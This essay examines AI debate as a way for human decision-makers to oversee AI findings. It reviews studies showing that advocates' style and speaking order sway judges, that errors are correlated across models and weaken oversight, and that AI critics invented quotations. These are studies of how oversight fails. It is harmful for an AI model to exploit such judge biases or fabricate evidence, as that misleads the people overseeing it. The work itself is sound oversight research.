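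The director could also order a test. If the director tested only the 158 findings that lost their debates, the tests would cover 44 of the AI's 50 errors. More than 99 percent of the other 842 findings would be right. On these assumptions, debate is much more useful for choosing what to check than for overruling the AI outright.

The AI's record also has to come from similar questions. An organisation that holds debates only about doubtful findings should expect the AI to be right less often on those than it is overall. If the AI is right 80 percent of the time on doubtful findings, a verdict against it from the same judge leaves only a 35 percent chance that it is right, and the director should usually overrule the AI. A judge who already considered the AI's record in reaching the verdict should not count it again.

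The calculation treats the verdict as the only new evidence, but a debate may also give the director something to check. If the project log shows that the nine cells with the additive had no leaks, the reason for excluding them no longer holds. The director can then reject the claim of a 30 percent gain, regardless of the AI's track record.

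## What can still mislead a person who hears both sides?

Debate relies on lies being easier to refute than to defend, but a refutation works only if it sways the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether something other than the evidence can sway judges. They changed how one advocate argued and kept the facts the same.

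### The same evidence in a different style

The experiment used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI advocate accused the culprit and another accused the innocent person the story's readers had suspected most. The judge had not read the story. Each advocate gave a selective account of the facts, then an accusation, then a rebuttal. The rules barred both from inventing anything.

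For each story, the researchers produced one ordinary debate and 16 altered ones. In each altered debate, one advocate used a style meant to exploit a known human bias. There were four such styles: padding the case with extra words, using specialist vocabulary, reasoning fallaciously, and repeatedly appealing to the facts stated at the start.

Each of 369 people judged one debate. The styles moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points (95 percent interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers gave the styles to the right side as often as to the wrong one, so the shift did not favour the right side.

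The first speaker won 66.9 percent of debates when it used one of the styles and 49.7 percent when its opponent did. Liu and colleagues halve that 17.2-point gap to get the 8.6 points, their estimate of the effect compared with an ordinary debate, in which neither side uses one. The ordinary debates don't fit this estimate very well, because the first speaker won 70.8 percent of them. In the raw figures, the styles helped second speakers a lot and first speakers not at all, but only 72 people judged an ordinary debate, so this could be chance.

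Liu and colleagues also kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. The result therefore shows that such debates can sway people, but not how often they would occur naturally. The estimated effects of the four styles were all between 7 and 11 points, but none was statistically significant by itself.

Khan and colleagues also selected arguments for their power to persuade a stand-in for the judge, so this selection is not as artificial as it may seem. Advocates built that way might pick up these styles without anyone asking for them. But Khan and colleagues gave both sides the same help, which may cancel out the advantage, while Liu and colleagues altered only one side.

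The opponent in the experiment also could not respond to the other side's change of style, because its own speeches were the same, word for word, in the ordinary and altered debates. In a live debate, it could point out a fallacy or complain about padding, and the styles might then work less well.

Judges rarely noticed the styles on their own. In altered debates, 55 percent reported some bias, compared with 49 percent in ordinary debates, and only 30 percent correctly identified the altered side. Judges who identified it were less likely to vote for it (48 percent, compared with 63 percent of the others). They were no better at finding the culprit, as expected, since the altered side was right about half the time. Judges answered these questions after voting, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

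The published figures imply that judges found the culprit only about 52 percent of the time, and they did no better in the ordinary debates. They evidently learned little from the arguments about who was guilty, and style may matter most when a judge has little else to go on. In a story about a stolen diamond necklace, the culprit's pointed heels had marked a deep carpet. Of the judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict, 29 of 34 were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons, several of whom suspected another guest because he had large pockets. But in a story about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence did no better than the rest.

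### Who speaks first

Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the advocate accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 percent when that advocate spoke second. In the ordinary debates, the figures were 75 and 32 percent. If speaking order really has this much influence, whoever sets it can affect the verdict more than an advocate with a good style can.

Liu and colleagues describe the order as balanced, but it was fixed within each story. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the comparison mixes speaking order with the difficulty of the stories. Suppose judges would be right a percent of the time in the first pair of stories and b percent in the second if order had no effect, and that speaking first adds d points to a side's chances. Accuracy is then a + d in the first pair and b − d in the second, so

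a − b + 2d = 22

Speaking first gives an 11-point advantage if the two pairs are equally hard, but no advantage if the first pair is 22 points easier.

On the ordinary debates, the AI judges were right in 5 of 12 verdicts when the advocate accusing the culprit spoke first and in 8 of 12 when that advocate spoke second. So the first pair of stories was not obviously easier for them. But 24 verdicts are very few, and AI judges may respond to speaking order differently from people.

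To separate order from difficulty, an experimenter has to show the same material in both orders. Koehler (2016) did this in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, randomly varying which of two short comments from disagreeing economists came first. The order had no significant effect on how much agreement people saw among economists in general. But people were more willing to say there was enough agreement to guide government policy when the supporting comment came first (an average rating of 3.25 out of 5, compared with 2.87). This suggests that order can matter, but perhaps much less than the 22-point gap implies.

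Randomising which side comes first keeps order effects from systematically favouring one side in an experiment, and it would do the same in a training process with thousands of verdicts. It doesn't help a director who reads a single briefing, because one side still comes first.

### Two equal pages about unequal evidence

Giving both sides equal space can misrepresent the evidence, a problem that critics of journalism call *false balance*. Suppose 38 of 40 laboratories found that an additive works. Each advocate gets one page, with room to describe two tests. The director reads about two successes and two failures, so the evidence looks evenly split even if every sentence is true.

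Koehler tested whether people can correct for false balance when they know how many experts hold each view. In one experiment, 393 people saw the results of a survey of leading economists. For example, 93 percent agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards, and 2 percent disagreed. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side, and they knew how Koehler had chosen the comments.

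On questions where the economists largely agreed, people who read the two comments perceived less agreement than those who saw only the percentages. They were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide policy. The comments had little effect on questions that divided the economists, such as whether a higher minimum wage makes it harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs.

In three earlier experiments, participants saw how many critics had liked or disliked each film and estimated its overall score. Adding excerpts from the best and worst reviews made people worse at separating acclaimed films from mediocre ones. The effect was about 0.3 standard deviations in two experiments and 0.59 in the third, where participants had to rate each excerpt before estimating the score. Reading both sides carefully may therefore not protect a director, and could make the problem worse.

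Koehler measured what people thought the experts believed, not what they concluded themselves. The closest test with AI-written arguments is the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, where adding an opposing explanation made people less accurate when ChatGPT's own answer was right. False balance would have this effect, but we can't tell from accuracy alone whether people thought the evidence was evenly divided.

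A balanced format can also lead people to trust content that doesn't deserve it. Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, built a chatbot that summarised four articles in line with mainstream climate science and four opposed to it, some of which called climate change a hoax. People with strong conspiracy beliefs trusted the chatbot more than other people did. Dolan (2026), in *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust of conspiracy believers*, reports Dubey's warning that the feature that made the chatbot appealing could legitimise misinformation if used carelessly. The study measured trust and usefulness, but it did not test whether people came away with a wrong idea of the science.

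A single adviser may not create false balance. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested whether language models retreat to it when a user is sceptical of science, and found that this was not their main failing. If that holds more widely, a two-sided briefing on a settled question introduces an error that the director would probably avoid by asking one model.

False balance can mislead AI judges too. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier fact-checking system, DebateCV, in which an AI moderator heard two opposed AI debaters. Without special training, the moderator defaulted to neutral verdicts even when the evidence was decisive.

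### Stating the weight of the evidence

Making the advocates say how much evidence there is on each side is likely to reduce false balance without removing it. According to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting*, readers gave less weight to climate change deniers after reading a statement that emphasised the broader expert consensus. But in Koehler's experiment, opposing comments still distorted people's impressions, even though the economists' percentages were as precise as such a statement can be.

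The requirement also changes what the advocates argue about. An advocate that must state in its first line that 38 of 40 laboratories found the opposite has conceded a great deal, so it has a strong reason to attack the count. It might argue that 30 of the laboratories tested cells from the same faulty batch. That could be very useful to the director, because 30 tests with the same flaw provide little more evidence than one. But arguing over what counts as a test could also fill the whole page, leaving no room to explain how the additive works.

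If a third AI model provides the weight instead, the director again has something close to a recommendation, and the pull towards yes that Benk and Miller measured returns. For a new finding, there may be nothing to count, because nobody else has tested the additive.

### Errors that both advocates share

Both sides may miss the decisive point, even when they are presented fairly. Studies by Rahman and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues each used two copies of a single model as the advocates. The judges still improved, but the researchers knew the right answer in advance and assigned it to one of the copies. Outside an experiment, nobody can guarantee that either advocate is arguing for the right answer.

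To find out how often models share errors, a researcher has to allow for the fact that good models agree often simply because they are good. If two models are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions. A standard measure of similarity counts only agreement beyond this:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

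where c_obs is how often the two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is how often independent models of the same accuracy would be. If these two models matched on 91 percent of questions, κ would be 0.5. Zero means independence and 1 means a perfect match.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure to use the models' stated probabilities and to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Goel and colleagues then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were, even though every comparison was between models from different developers. So as AI errors become harder for people to spot, a second AI may also become less likely to spot them.

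### Would a rival developer's model help?

A director who doesn't want two copies of one model can get the second advocate from another company. Several studies have measured how much independence this might bring, but they all used AI models' own answers, not debates.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random guesses among the wrong options. Pairs from the same developer agreed only about 2 percentage points more often. Pairs in which each model was one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than an average pair.

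The developer mattered more on a second leaderboard of 349 models, where a shared developer added about 7 points, a shared base architecture about 8, and the same increase in accuracy 5. But a different company name doesn't guarantee a different model. On the first leaderboard, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

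Other researchers have measured how strongly models' errors correlate, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) does this for rough numerical estimates, and *Hidden Clones* (2026) for questions about images. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by models from three rival companies, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines AI judges, including two that differed only in the random seed used for training.

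| Study | Closely related models | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | 0.91 (same model asked twice) | 0.59 |
| *Hidden Clones* | 0.67 (same family) | 0.53 (different families) |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 0.36–0.39 (same model, different training seed) | 0.24 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Not reported | 0.77 (different developers) |

The rows are not directly comparable because the tasks and measures differ. In each of the first three, though, less closely related models are less correlated than close relatives. None of the correlations is near zero. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual correlation between human forecasters.

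To see what such figures mean for a briefing, suppose two models are each wrong on 10 percent of questions. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is

0.1 + 0.9ρ

Given the correlations in *Hidden Clones*, when the first model is wrong, the chance that the second is also wrong is about 70 percent if they are from the same family and 58 percent if they are from different families. If their errors were independent, it would be 10 percent. Choosing a model from another family therefore helps, but the second model would still be wrong in more than half of the cases where the director most needs it.

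Using models from different families doesn't reliably reduce shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that drawing AI judges from different families did not consistently make their errors more diverse, and *Shared Item-Level Error* found no clear difference in error correlation between models from the same family and models from different families.

The study by Pavlíček and colleagues comes closest to a debate, though it has no human judge. One AI model proposes quoted evidence about a claim, a second looks for counter-evidence, and a third audits each quotation without knowing which model proposed it or what it was meant to show. The outcome depended on which model audited the quotations and hardly at all on which models proposed them. When the system reached a verdict, using an auditor from a different model family did not make that verdict more accurate or more independent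 of a single AI judge reading the same evidence.

These results may overstate how much shared errors harm debate. Most of them come from models answering without an assigned side. An advocate told to attack an answer may find a flaw it would have missed if asked for its own opinion. The correlations also partly reflect questions that are hard for every model, and on some of those an advocate could still point to a record that settles the matter.

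*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. There are still some grounds for hope, because at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions. So when the best model was wrong, another model was right about five times out of six.

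That lone model would lose a vote, but a debate would let it present the relevant law to the judge. However, a briefing has room for only one opponent, and nobody knows in advance which of the other 14 models to choose.

### When the right answer has no advocate

Judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment had to choose between two suspects, one of whom was always guilty. A real question may have a third answer that neither advocate defends.

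Suppose the director thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the additive extends battery life by 30 percent, a 30 percent chance that it does nothing, and a 40 percent chance that it adds about 6 percent. One advocate argues for the 30 percent gain and the other argues for no effect. The debate completely demolishes the first claim. A director who considers only the two positions on offer will now be certain that the additive does nothing. But the probability of no effect should rise only to

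0.3 / (0.3 + 0.4) ≈ 43 percent

and the small gain, which nobody mentioned, is now the likeliest answer at 57 percent.

If both advocates' original answers are wrong, neither has a reason to say so. Irving and colleagues' rule against switching answers partway through keeps the debate on one question, but it also penalizes an advocate for admitting this. If two similar models also choose which answers to debate, they may well overlook the same third answer.

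Debating a claim against its denial covers every possibility, since "the additive does not add 30 percent" includes every result other than 30 percent. However, the opposing advocate can then win without saying how much the additive does add. If the additive makes each cell cost 4 percent more, the director needs to know whether the gain is 6 percent or zero.

A judge could also be allowed to say that the evidence doesn't settle the question. Pavlíček and colleagues' AI system had this option and overused it. It declined to decide on almost half of 300 claims, even though the researchers had supplied the relevant evidence, so it was right on at most 164 of them. A single small AI judge was right on 186. When the researchers removed the relevant evidence and left only passages about other claims, the system and the single AI judges still reached a verdict on 7 to 14 percent of claims.

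## Is the decision still the human's own after a two-sided briefing?

A director who signs everything that a 95-percent-accurate AI recommends will be right 95 percent of the time without judging anything, so accuracy can't show whether a decision is the human's own. A drop in deference like the one Recchia and colleagues found can't show this either, because a person who defers less to the AI's answer may be deferring instead to whichever advocate argued better.

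"Independent judgment" is easier to test as four questions:

- Would the verdict change if only the advocates' skill or speaking order changed?
- Can the judge check the point on which the case turns?
- Who chose the question and the two options?
- Can the judge give reasons that hold up without the transcript?

### Putting the questions to the director

Suppose the live debate persuades the director to approve the additive because a technician's note seems to show that the nine excluded cells had bad seals. If the director would have said no in the same debate with a clumsier advocate for the additive quoting the same note, the verdict depended on the presentation. Liu and colleagues found that style alone can change verdicts in this way. But if the clumsier advocate never found the note, the director would have less evidence and should perhaps say no. A fair test of the advocates' influence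 therefore has to hold the evidence fixed. It also has to check that the verdict changes when the evidence does, because a director who rejects every finding would also be unaffected by presentation.

The director can open the project log, read the note and compare its cell numbers with the list of exclusions in a few minutes. Checking whether a leaking seal shortens a cell's life enough to justify excluding it would be much harder. If the decision had depended on that, the director would have had to take somebody's word for it.

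Somebody other than the director framed the question as whether to accept a 30 percent gain. If the question had been whether a 6 percent gain is worth a 4 percent rise in cost, the same facts might have led to a different decision. The director can guard against this by writing down, before reading anything, what result would justify pilot production.

*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a related idea with 21 people who chose investments for an imaginary cautious saver. One AI assistant recommended funds. The other asked people to write out their plan and reasons, then inserted feedback into their text. The second assistant fitted better with people's own thinking and led to slightly better portfolios, while the first offered more new ideas for less effort. Participants split evenly on which assistant they preferred. The sample is too small to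 settle much, and participants were still choosing from 31 funds that the researchers had picked.

A week later, the head of finance asks why the director approved the additive. If the director says, "A technician recorded bad seals on those nine cells before the lifetime results came in," the head of finance can look it up, whereas "The advocate in favour had an answer for everything" only describes the debate. Across all the stories Liu and colleagues used, judges whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others, though careful readers may simply be better at both judging and explaining. People can also decide well without being able to say why. In the study by Sekwenz and colleagues, two-sided arguments improved people's choices but not their written reasons.

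### A novice between two experts

Philosophers worked on the director's problem before language models existed. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can justifiably trust one of two disagreeing experts without becoming an expert. He calls a statement *esoteric* if the layperson cannot tell whether it is true, and *exoteric* if they can. Most of what experts say in support of their conclusions is esoteric.

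A layperson can sometimes follow an argument directly, by seeing that its premises are true and support the conclusion. The director does this when reading the note. Usually, though, the layperson can't tell whether the premises are true or how strongly they support the conclusion, and the rival expert disputes both.

The alternative is to judge the experts by how they argue. If one expert has a rebuttal to everything the other puts forward, and the other never rebuts anything, Goldman thinks a layperson may reasonably infer that the first expert knows more and is therefore more likely to be right. He puts less weight on quick, smooth replies, since a well-coached witness can produce them.

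A director who judges experts in this way is still relying on them. The director has a reason to trust an expert, but no independent reason to think that the nine cells were faulty. If the expert who argues better knows less, the director won't notice, because the director never examined the claim itself.

Such reliance can still be rational. The philosopher John Hardwig held that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman replies that a layperson who lacks the expert's reasons can still have good reasons to believe that the expert has some. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether this leaves novices with better-justified judgments.

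AI advocates complicate the inference. Goldman's experts each hold the view they defend, so evidence that one of them knows more is evidence for that view. Two copies of one model have the same knowledge and argue whichever side they are assigned. If one copy argues better, the director can't attribute that to greater expertise and has to infer that its side was easier to defend. To conclude that this side is true, the director also has to assume, as Irving and colleagues do, that the true side is usually easier to defend. If the advocates are different models, one may win only because it is more capable.

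AI advocates also leave fewer points unanswered, so the decision-maker has fewer clues that one side lacks a good reply. A human expert who has no good reply may fall silent, but a language model can nearly always produce something that sounds like a good reply.

### Goldman's other cues

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, describes the choice between rival AI systems as nearly identical to Goldman's problem. The comparison is useful even if an AI system isn't an expert in the full human sense. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that AI can still be a source of authority and trust, and that it may belong with both experts and scientific instruments.

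Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between experts: their arguments, their interests, agreement from other experts, appraisals by qualified people, and their track records. Appraisals, such as a model's test scores, can't help someone choose between two copies of the same model. Interests, agreement and track records need more discussion.

Goldman says that if one expert has a distorting interest and the other shows no sign of one, a layperson with nothing else to go on should trust the other. He cites a review of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. In an adversarial briefing, both advocates are trying to win, so their motives give the decision-maker no reason to trust one over the other. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero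 (2016) asks what to do when all the experts may be biased, and suggests that this is the usual situation. It still helps to know who supplied the advocates, because two models from one company may share an interest.

**Agreement.** The director could ask other AI models for their opinion without assigning them a side. Goldman points out that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. The size of the boost is

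P(second agrees | first is right) / P(second agrees | first is wrong)

Suppose two models are each right on 90 percent of yes-or-no questions, and either answer is equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent, the second model's agreement multiplies the odds that the first is right by 9, which raises the probability from 90 to almost 99 percent. *Hidden Clones* found an error correlation of 0.53 between model families on image questions. With that correlation, agreement multiplies the odds by only about 1.65, and the probability rises to 94 percent.

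Coady's *When experts disagree* disputes Goldman's principle that agreement between experts who aren't independent adds no evidence. But models from different families are partly independent, so their agreement is some evidence whether Coady or Goldman is right.

**Track records** may be a layperson's best evidence, according to Goldman, because claims that only experts can assess now may later become ones that anyone can check. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can see whether it happens. Seven weeks of charging and discharging will show whether a battery claim was right. An advocate's own record is of little use, though, because even a flawless model will defend many false claims if someone assigns them to it. The useful record is that of the whole procedure, including the advocates, the rules and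 the judge.

### Does reliance only move to the format?

The argument that it does has three premises:

1. The judge cannot verify what the advocates say.
2. The verdict therefore rests on how the contest went.
3. How the contest goes depends on whether the advocates are well matched, how somebody framed the question, and rules that other people chose.

If all three are true, the second advocate has only moved the director's reliance to the format.

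The judge can verify some of what the advocates say. A director who reads the technician's note and compares the cell numbers is verifying something, and so is a judge who checks step 618 of a 1,000-step calculation. An auditor who samples a company's invoices also leaves most of them unread, but we don't usually say the auditor merely trusted the accountants.

However, the director verified only the note, which looked decisive because the advocates said nothing about everything else. They might both have overlooked a fault in the lifetime records of the other 49 cells. The auditor is better off because a good auditor chooses which invoices to read.

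A rejection can rest on the director's own check more fully than an approval can. If the note concerns other cells, the director has found a real gap in the case for the additive, whatever the advocates' motives or abilities. If the note checks out, the director has learned only that one objection failed, and the decision to approve still depends on the opposing advocate having found the best objection.

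The inference from "cannot verify" to "rests on how the contest went" is also incomplete. A director who can check nothing in the log still knows that four earlier additives failed, and may know how often the AI has been right. The contest may also be evidence of the truth. In Khan and colleagues' tournament with AI judges, more persuasive advocates led to more correct verdicts. But a director who counts on this pattern is relying on a result from other debates. The premise is most convincing for a judge with no relevant knowledge and nothing to look up.

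It is hard to deny that the outcome depends on how other people set up the debate. The best reply is that relying on their setup can be reasonable. The director already trusts pressure gauges without knowing how they work, because they have a good record and somebody calibrates them. A debate procedure with an equally good record might deserve similar trust.

Philosophers disagree about how far such trust should go. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) examines the view that the outputs of a demonstrably superior AI should replace a user's own reasons. He shows that the standard objections to such deference, including that it is uncritical and entrenches errors, are stronger for AI because AI is opaque and its authority reinforces itself. The rival view, as Bell explains, treats an AI's judgment as one consideration among many. On this view, a director who doubts the additive after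 four failures should weigh those doubts against the debate's verdict, unless the verdict already reflects them.

Either way, the director needs to know that the procedure is reliable, and a short record is weak evidence of that. If 18 of the procedure's first 20 verdicts were right, its long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 percent. The record may also miss wrongful rejections. Pilot production eventually exposes the useless additives that the director approved, but nobody finds out about the good ones that the director rejected, so a procedure that turned down half of all good additives could look excellent for years.

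The reply about reliable procedures also leaves the director relying on the format, and shows at most that this may be justified. The reply that the director can check the decisive point is stronger, because a check provides a basis for judgment that doesn't depend on the format, though its strength depends on how good the check is.

### What a human check has to achieve

Zhang and colleagues describe the quality of a check with two numbers. The first, q, is the highest chance that a false claim will pass even if the person carries out the check correctly. The second, c, is the lowest chance that the person will carry it out correctly. Allowing for both kinds of failure, a false claim passes with probability at most

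1 − c(1 − q)

Suppose that when a system wrongly excludes some cells, there is a 20 percent chance that the log contains a note that seems to justify the exclusion. If the director reads the log correctly 90 percent of the time, a wrongful exclusion passes the check up to 28 percent of the time.

In the scheme that Zhang and colleagues propose, a running score starts at 1, and each passed check divides it by 0.28, which multiplies it by about 3.6. The person rejects the claim if any check fails, and accepts it once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable chance of approving a false claim. For a δ of 5 percent, the score has to reach 20, which takes three passed checks. The limit of 0.28 has to hold for each check, whatever happened in the earlier ones.

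A true claim must also pass all three checks. If the AI always supplies the right records, the scheme guarantees this with probability 0.9³, or about 73 percent. Adding checks therefore protects against overreliance but risks more underreliance.

Several easy checks can be more reliable than one hard one. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a person to check an AI's multiplication of two 20-by-20 tables of numbers. Redoing the whole multiplication would catch any error if done perfectly, but on their assumptions a slip could let a wrong answer through 6.2 percent of the time. Five smaller randomised checks reduce that to 3.3 percent. The result depends on how hard they assumed each task to be. If the full multiplication is somewhat easier for people than they assumed, it meets the target error rate too.

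Random checks work badly when a single flaw could be anywhere. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a conference schedule has 100 requirements and the organiser checks one at random each time, with 90 percent reliability, reaching the 5 percent target takes 332 checks. Checking every requirement once would take 100, less than a third as many.

An opponent can do much better by saying where to look. Zhang and colleagues consider only one AI, but their formula is easy to adapt. If the opponent points to a real flaw with probability s whenever there is one, and a correct check always confirms it, a false claim gets through one check with probability at most

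1 − cs

If c is 0.9 and s is 0.8, this is again 0.28, but after one check instead of hundreds. If s is only 0.4 because the opponent shares many of the first AI's blind spots, it rises to 0.64.

In relying on the contest, the director now relies mainly on s, the opposing advocate's chance of finding a flaw. A random draw from a complete list has a known chance of finding one, however cunning the AI is. Nobody can guarantee s in the same way, because it depends on the advocate's skill, its access to the files and the errors it shares with the first AI. The director can't learn anything about s from reading the note, even very carefully.

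We don't know much about c either. Zhang and colleagues say nobody has tested whether people can perform the checks they propose reliably enough. Being reliable on average wouldn't be sufficient, because an AI could give accurate information in a form that makes mistakes likely. For example, it might list the nine cells by manufacturer's serial number when the note uses laboratory labels.

### An experiment that separates the two views

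Researchers could test whether judges follow the evidence or the contest between the advocates by varying each separately. They would start with a set of analyses like the one of the battery additive, each with a fixed packet of records. One record in each packet would be decisive and have two versions. In the battery case, the finding is sound if the note names the nine excluded cells and wrong if it names different ones.

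Both advocates receive the whole packet and may cite nothing else. One is a strong model and the other a weak one, and the researchers swap their sides for half of the judges. The researchers also randomise which advocate speaks first. Half of the judges can open the records, while the others have only the advocates' descriptions.

The table gives invented approval rates for two kinds of judge.

| Decisive record | Stronger advocate | Judges who follow the evidence | Judges who follow the contest |
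|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the finding | In favour | 83% | 78% |
| Supports the finding | Against | 77% | 38% |
| Undermines the finding | In favour | 23% | 62% |
| Undermines the finding | Against | 17% | 22% |

For judges who follow the evidence, changing the record moves approval by 60 points on average, and swapping the advocates moves it by 6. For judges who follow the contest, changing the record moves approval by 16 points, and swapping the advocates moves it by 40.

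An ordinary accuracy test could easily fail to show the difference between the two groups. If the stronger advocate were always on the right side, the groups would be right 83 and 78 percent of the time, but if it were always on the wrong side, they would be right 77 and 38 percent of the time. Judges who mostly reward good arguing can therefore still be highly accurate in a debate experiment if the right side usually argues better.

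If swapping the advocates changes decisions much less among judges who can open the records than among those who can't, checking restores some independence. An equal effect in both groups would support the view that judges only shift their reliance to the format. Liu and colleagues came closest to this design, but they didn't vary the evidence or give their judges any records to open.

The experiment would need many more verdicts than the 369 that Liu and colleagues had. By the usual statistical standards, it would take about 800 to detect a 10-point effect of swapping the advocates, and about 3,100 to show that access to the records shrinks the effect by 10 points.

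Another group of judges should get the records as a plain list, with no advocates. If they do as well as the judges who heard advocates, the arguments added nothing to the evidence. Logging which records each judge opened and whether they read them correctly would also help, by giving a first estimate of c. Zhang and colleagues suggest similar logging for a study of their own scheme.

Because everyone gets the same packet, this design can't measure how well an opponent searches. To measure that, researchers could plant known flaws in 100 analyses, give the opponent the full files and count how many of the flaws it finds. The result would estimate s for flaws of that kind.

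The remaining two questions need only small additions. A day after the verdict, judges could write their reasons without the transcript, and others could check them against the records. Some judges could write their own list of possible decisions before the briefing. If many of them list a smaller test of the additive, and judges who see only "accept" and "reject" never ask for one, whoever wrote the two options has made part of the decision.

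## How should such a briefing be built, and how much human time does it take?

Every part of a briefing uses some of the director's half hour. The shortest version is the finding plus one objection. A reply, a set of records or a second judge is worth adding only if it improves the decision enough to justify the extra minutes.

### One objection or a full exchange?

Rebuttals are the obvious part of the briefing to cut. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, debate beat a single assigned adviser by nine percentage points with an AI judge, but rebuttals contributed only two of those points. Four came from having the judge score an argument for each answer separately and averaging the results, and three came from showing it both arguments side by side.

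*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* replaces the second advocate with a critic. One AI model solves a coding or logic problem, another agrees or disagrees and gives reasons, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added maths problems. Debate beat a lone adviser in five of its eight combinations of models and tasks (see table). The score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

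| Task and models | Solution only | Solution and its defence | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic, Claude Opus | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code, larger Qwen | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Maths, larger Qwen | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths, gpt-oss | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the first critique, and further exchanges made no consistent difference. In maths, the judge did worse after reading the solver's defence than after reading only the solution. A director might do better with the finding and one good objection than with two pages of advocacy.

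In the three logic and code combinations shown here, adding a critic made the judge accept wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, with little change in how often it rejected right ones. Si and colleagues got a worse result with people, who rejected more right answers after reading a second explanation.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. One judge, a small gpt-oss model working on code, gained nothing from the critic. It did its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. Elasky and colleagues suspect that even the judges that improved were mostly rubber-stamping a critic that was usually right. Before relying on a briefing, an organisation could run it on old findings whose outcome is known, to test whether the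 critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks what it says.

Unlike an advocate, this critic was free to agree with the solution. A researcher who works on debate commented that the method "just sounds like a scaffolded grader" and that the adversarial case is the one that needs testing. But for the director, a critic that may agree has an advantage, because its objection is itself a reason for doubt.

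All of these judges were AIs. The experiments that found debate helped human judges allowed rebuttals, but none tested the same arguments without them. People may need rebuttals more than the AI judges did, because a director who cannot redo the analysis has no other quick way to learn that the nine treated cells among the 11 excluded had leaking seals.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They weakened an AI judge until it probably could not solve the maths problems itself, and its verdicts held up better when the solver could reply to the critic. With a stronger judge, the reply made no difference. One objection and one reply therefore seem a reasonable default for a human reader, with further rounds only if the reader asks.

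### Evidence that the director can check

The AI judge in Khan and colleagues' study did best when it saw only verified quotations, whether from one adviser or two advocates, because free-form arguments made it easier for the side with the wrong answer to mislead. The researchers kept the arguments in the main experiment because human readers would find that format more natural.

It may be safer for the program to delete any quotation that doesn't match the source than to label it unverified, because AI judges sometimes believed quotations with that label despite instructions to trust only verified ones. The program should also check what advocates quote from each other, because in the experiment with the weakened judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution it was attacking.

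A research result offers other things to check. Khan and colleagues suggest simulators for debates about mathematics and experimental data for debates about physics. For the director, the options might look like this:

| Evidence | What a program can confirm | What the director still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation from the project log | The log contains these words | Whether the entry is accurate |
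| Rerun with the 11 excluded cells put back | The gain falls from 30 to 6 percent | Whether there was a good reason to exclude them |
| Raw measurements | The chart matches the data | Whether the sensors worked |
| Formal proof | Every step follows from earlier ones | Whether the theorem says what the director needs to know |

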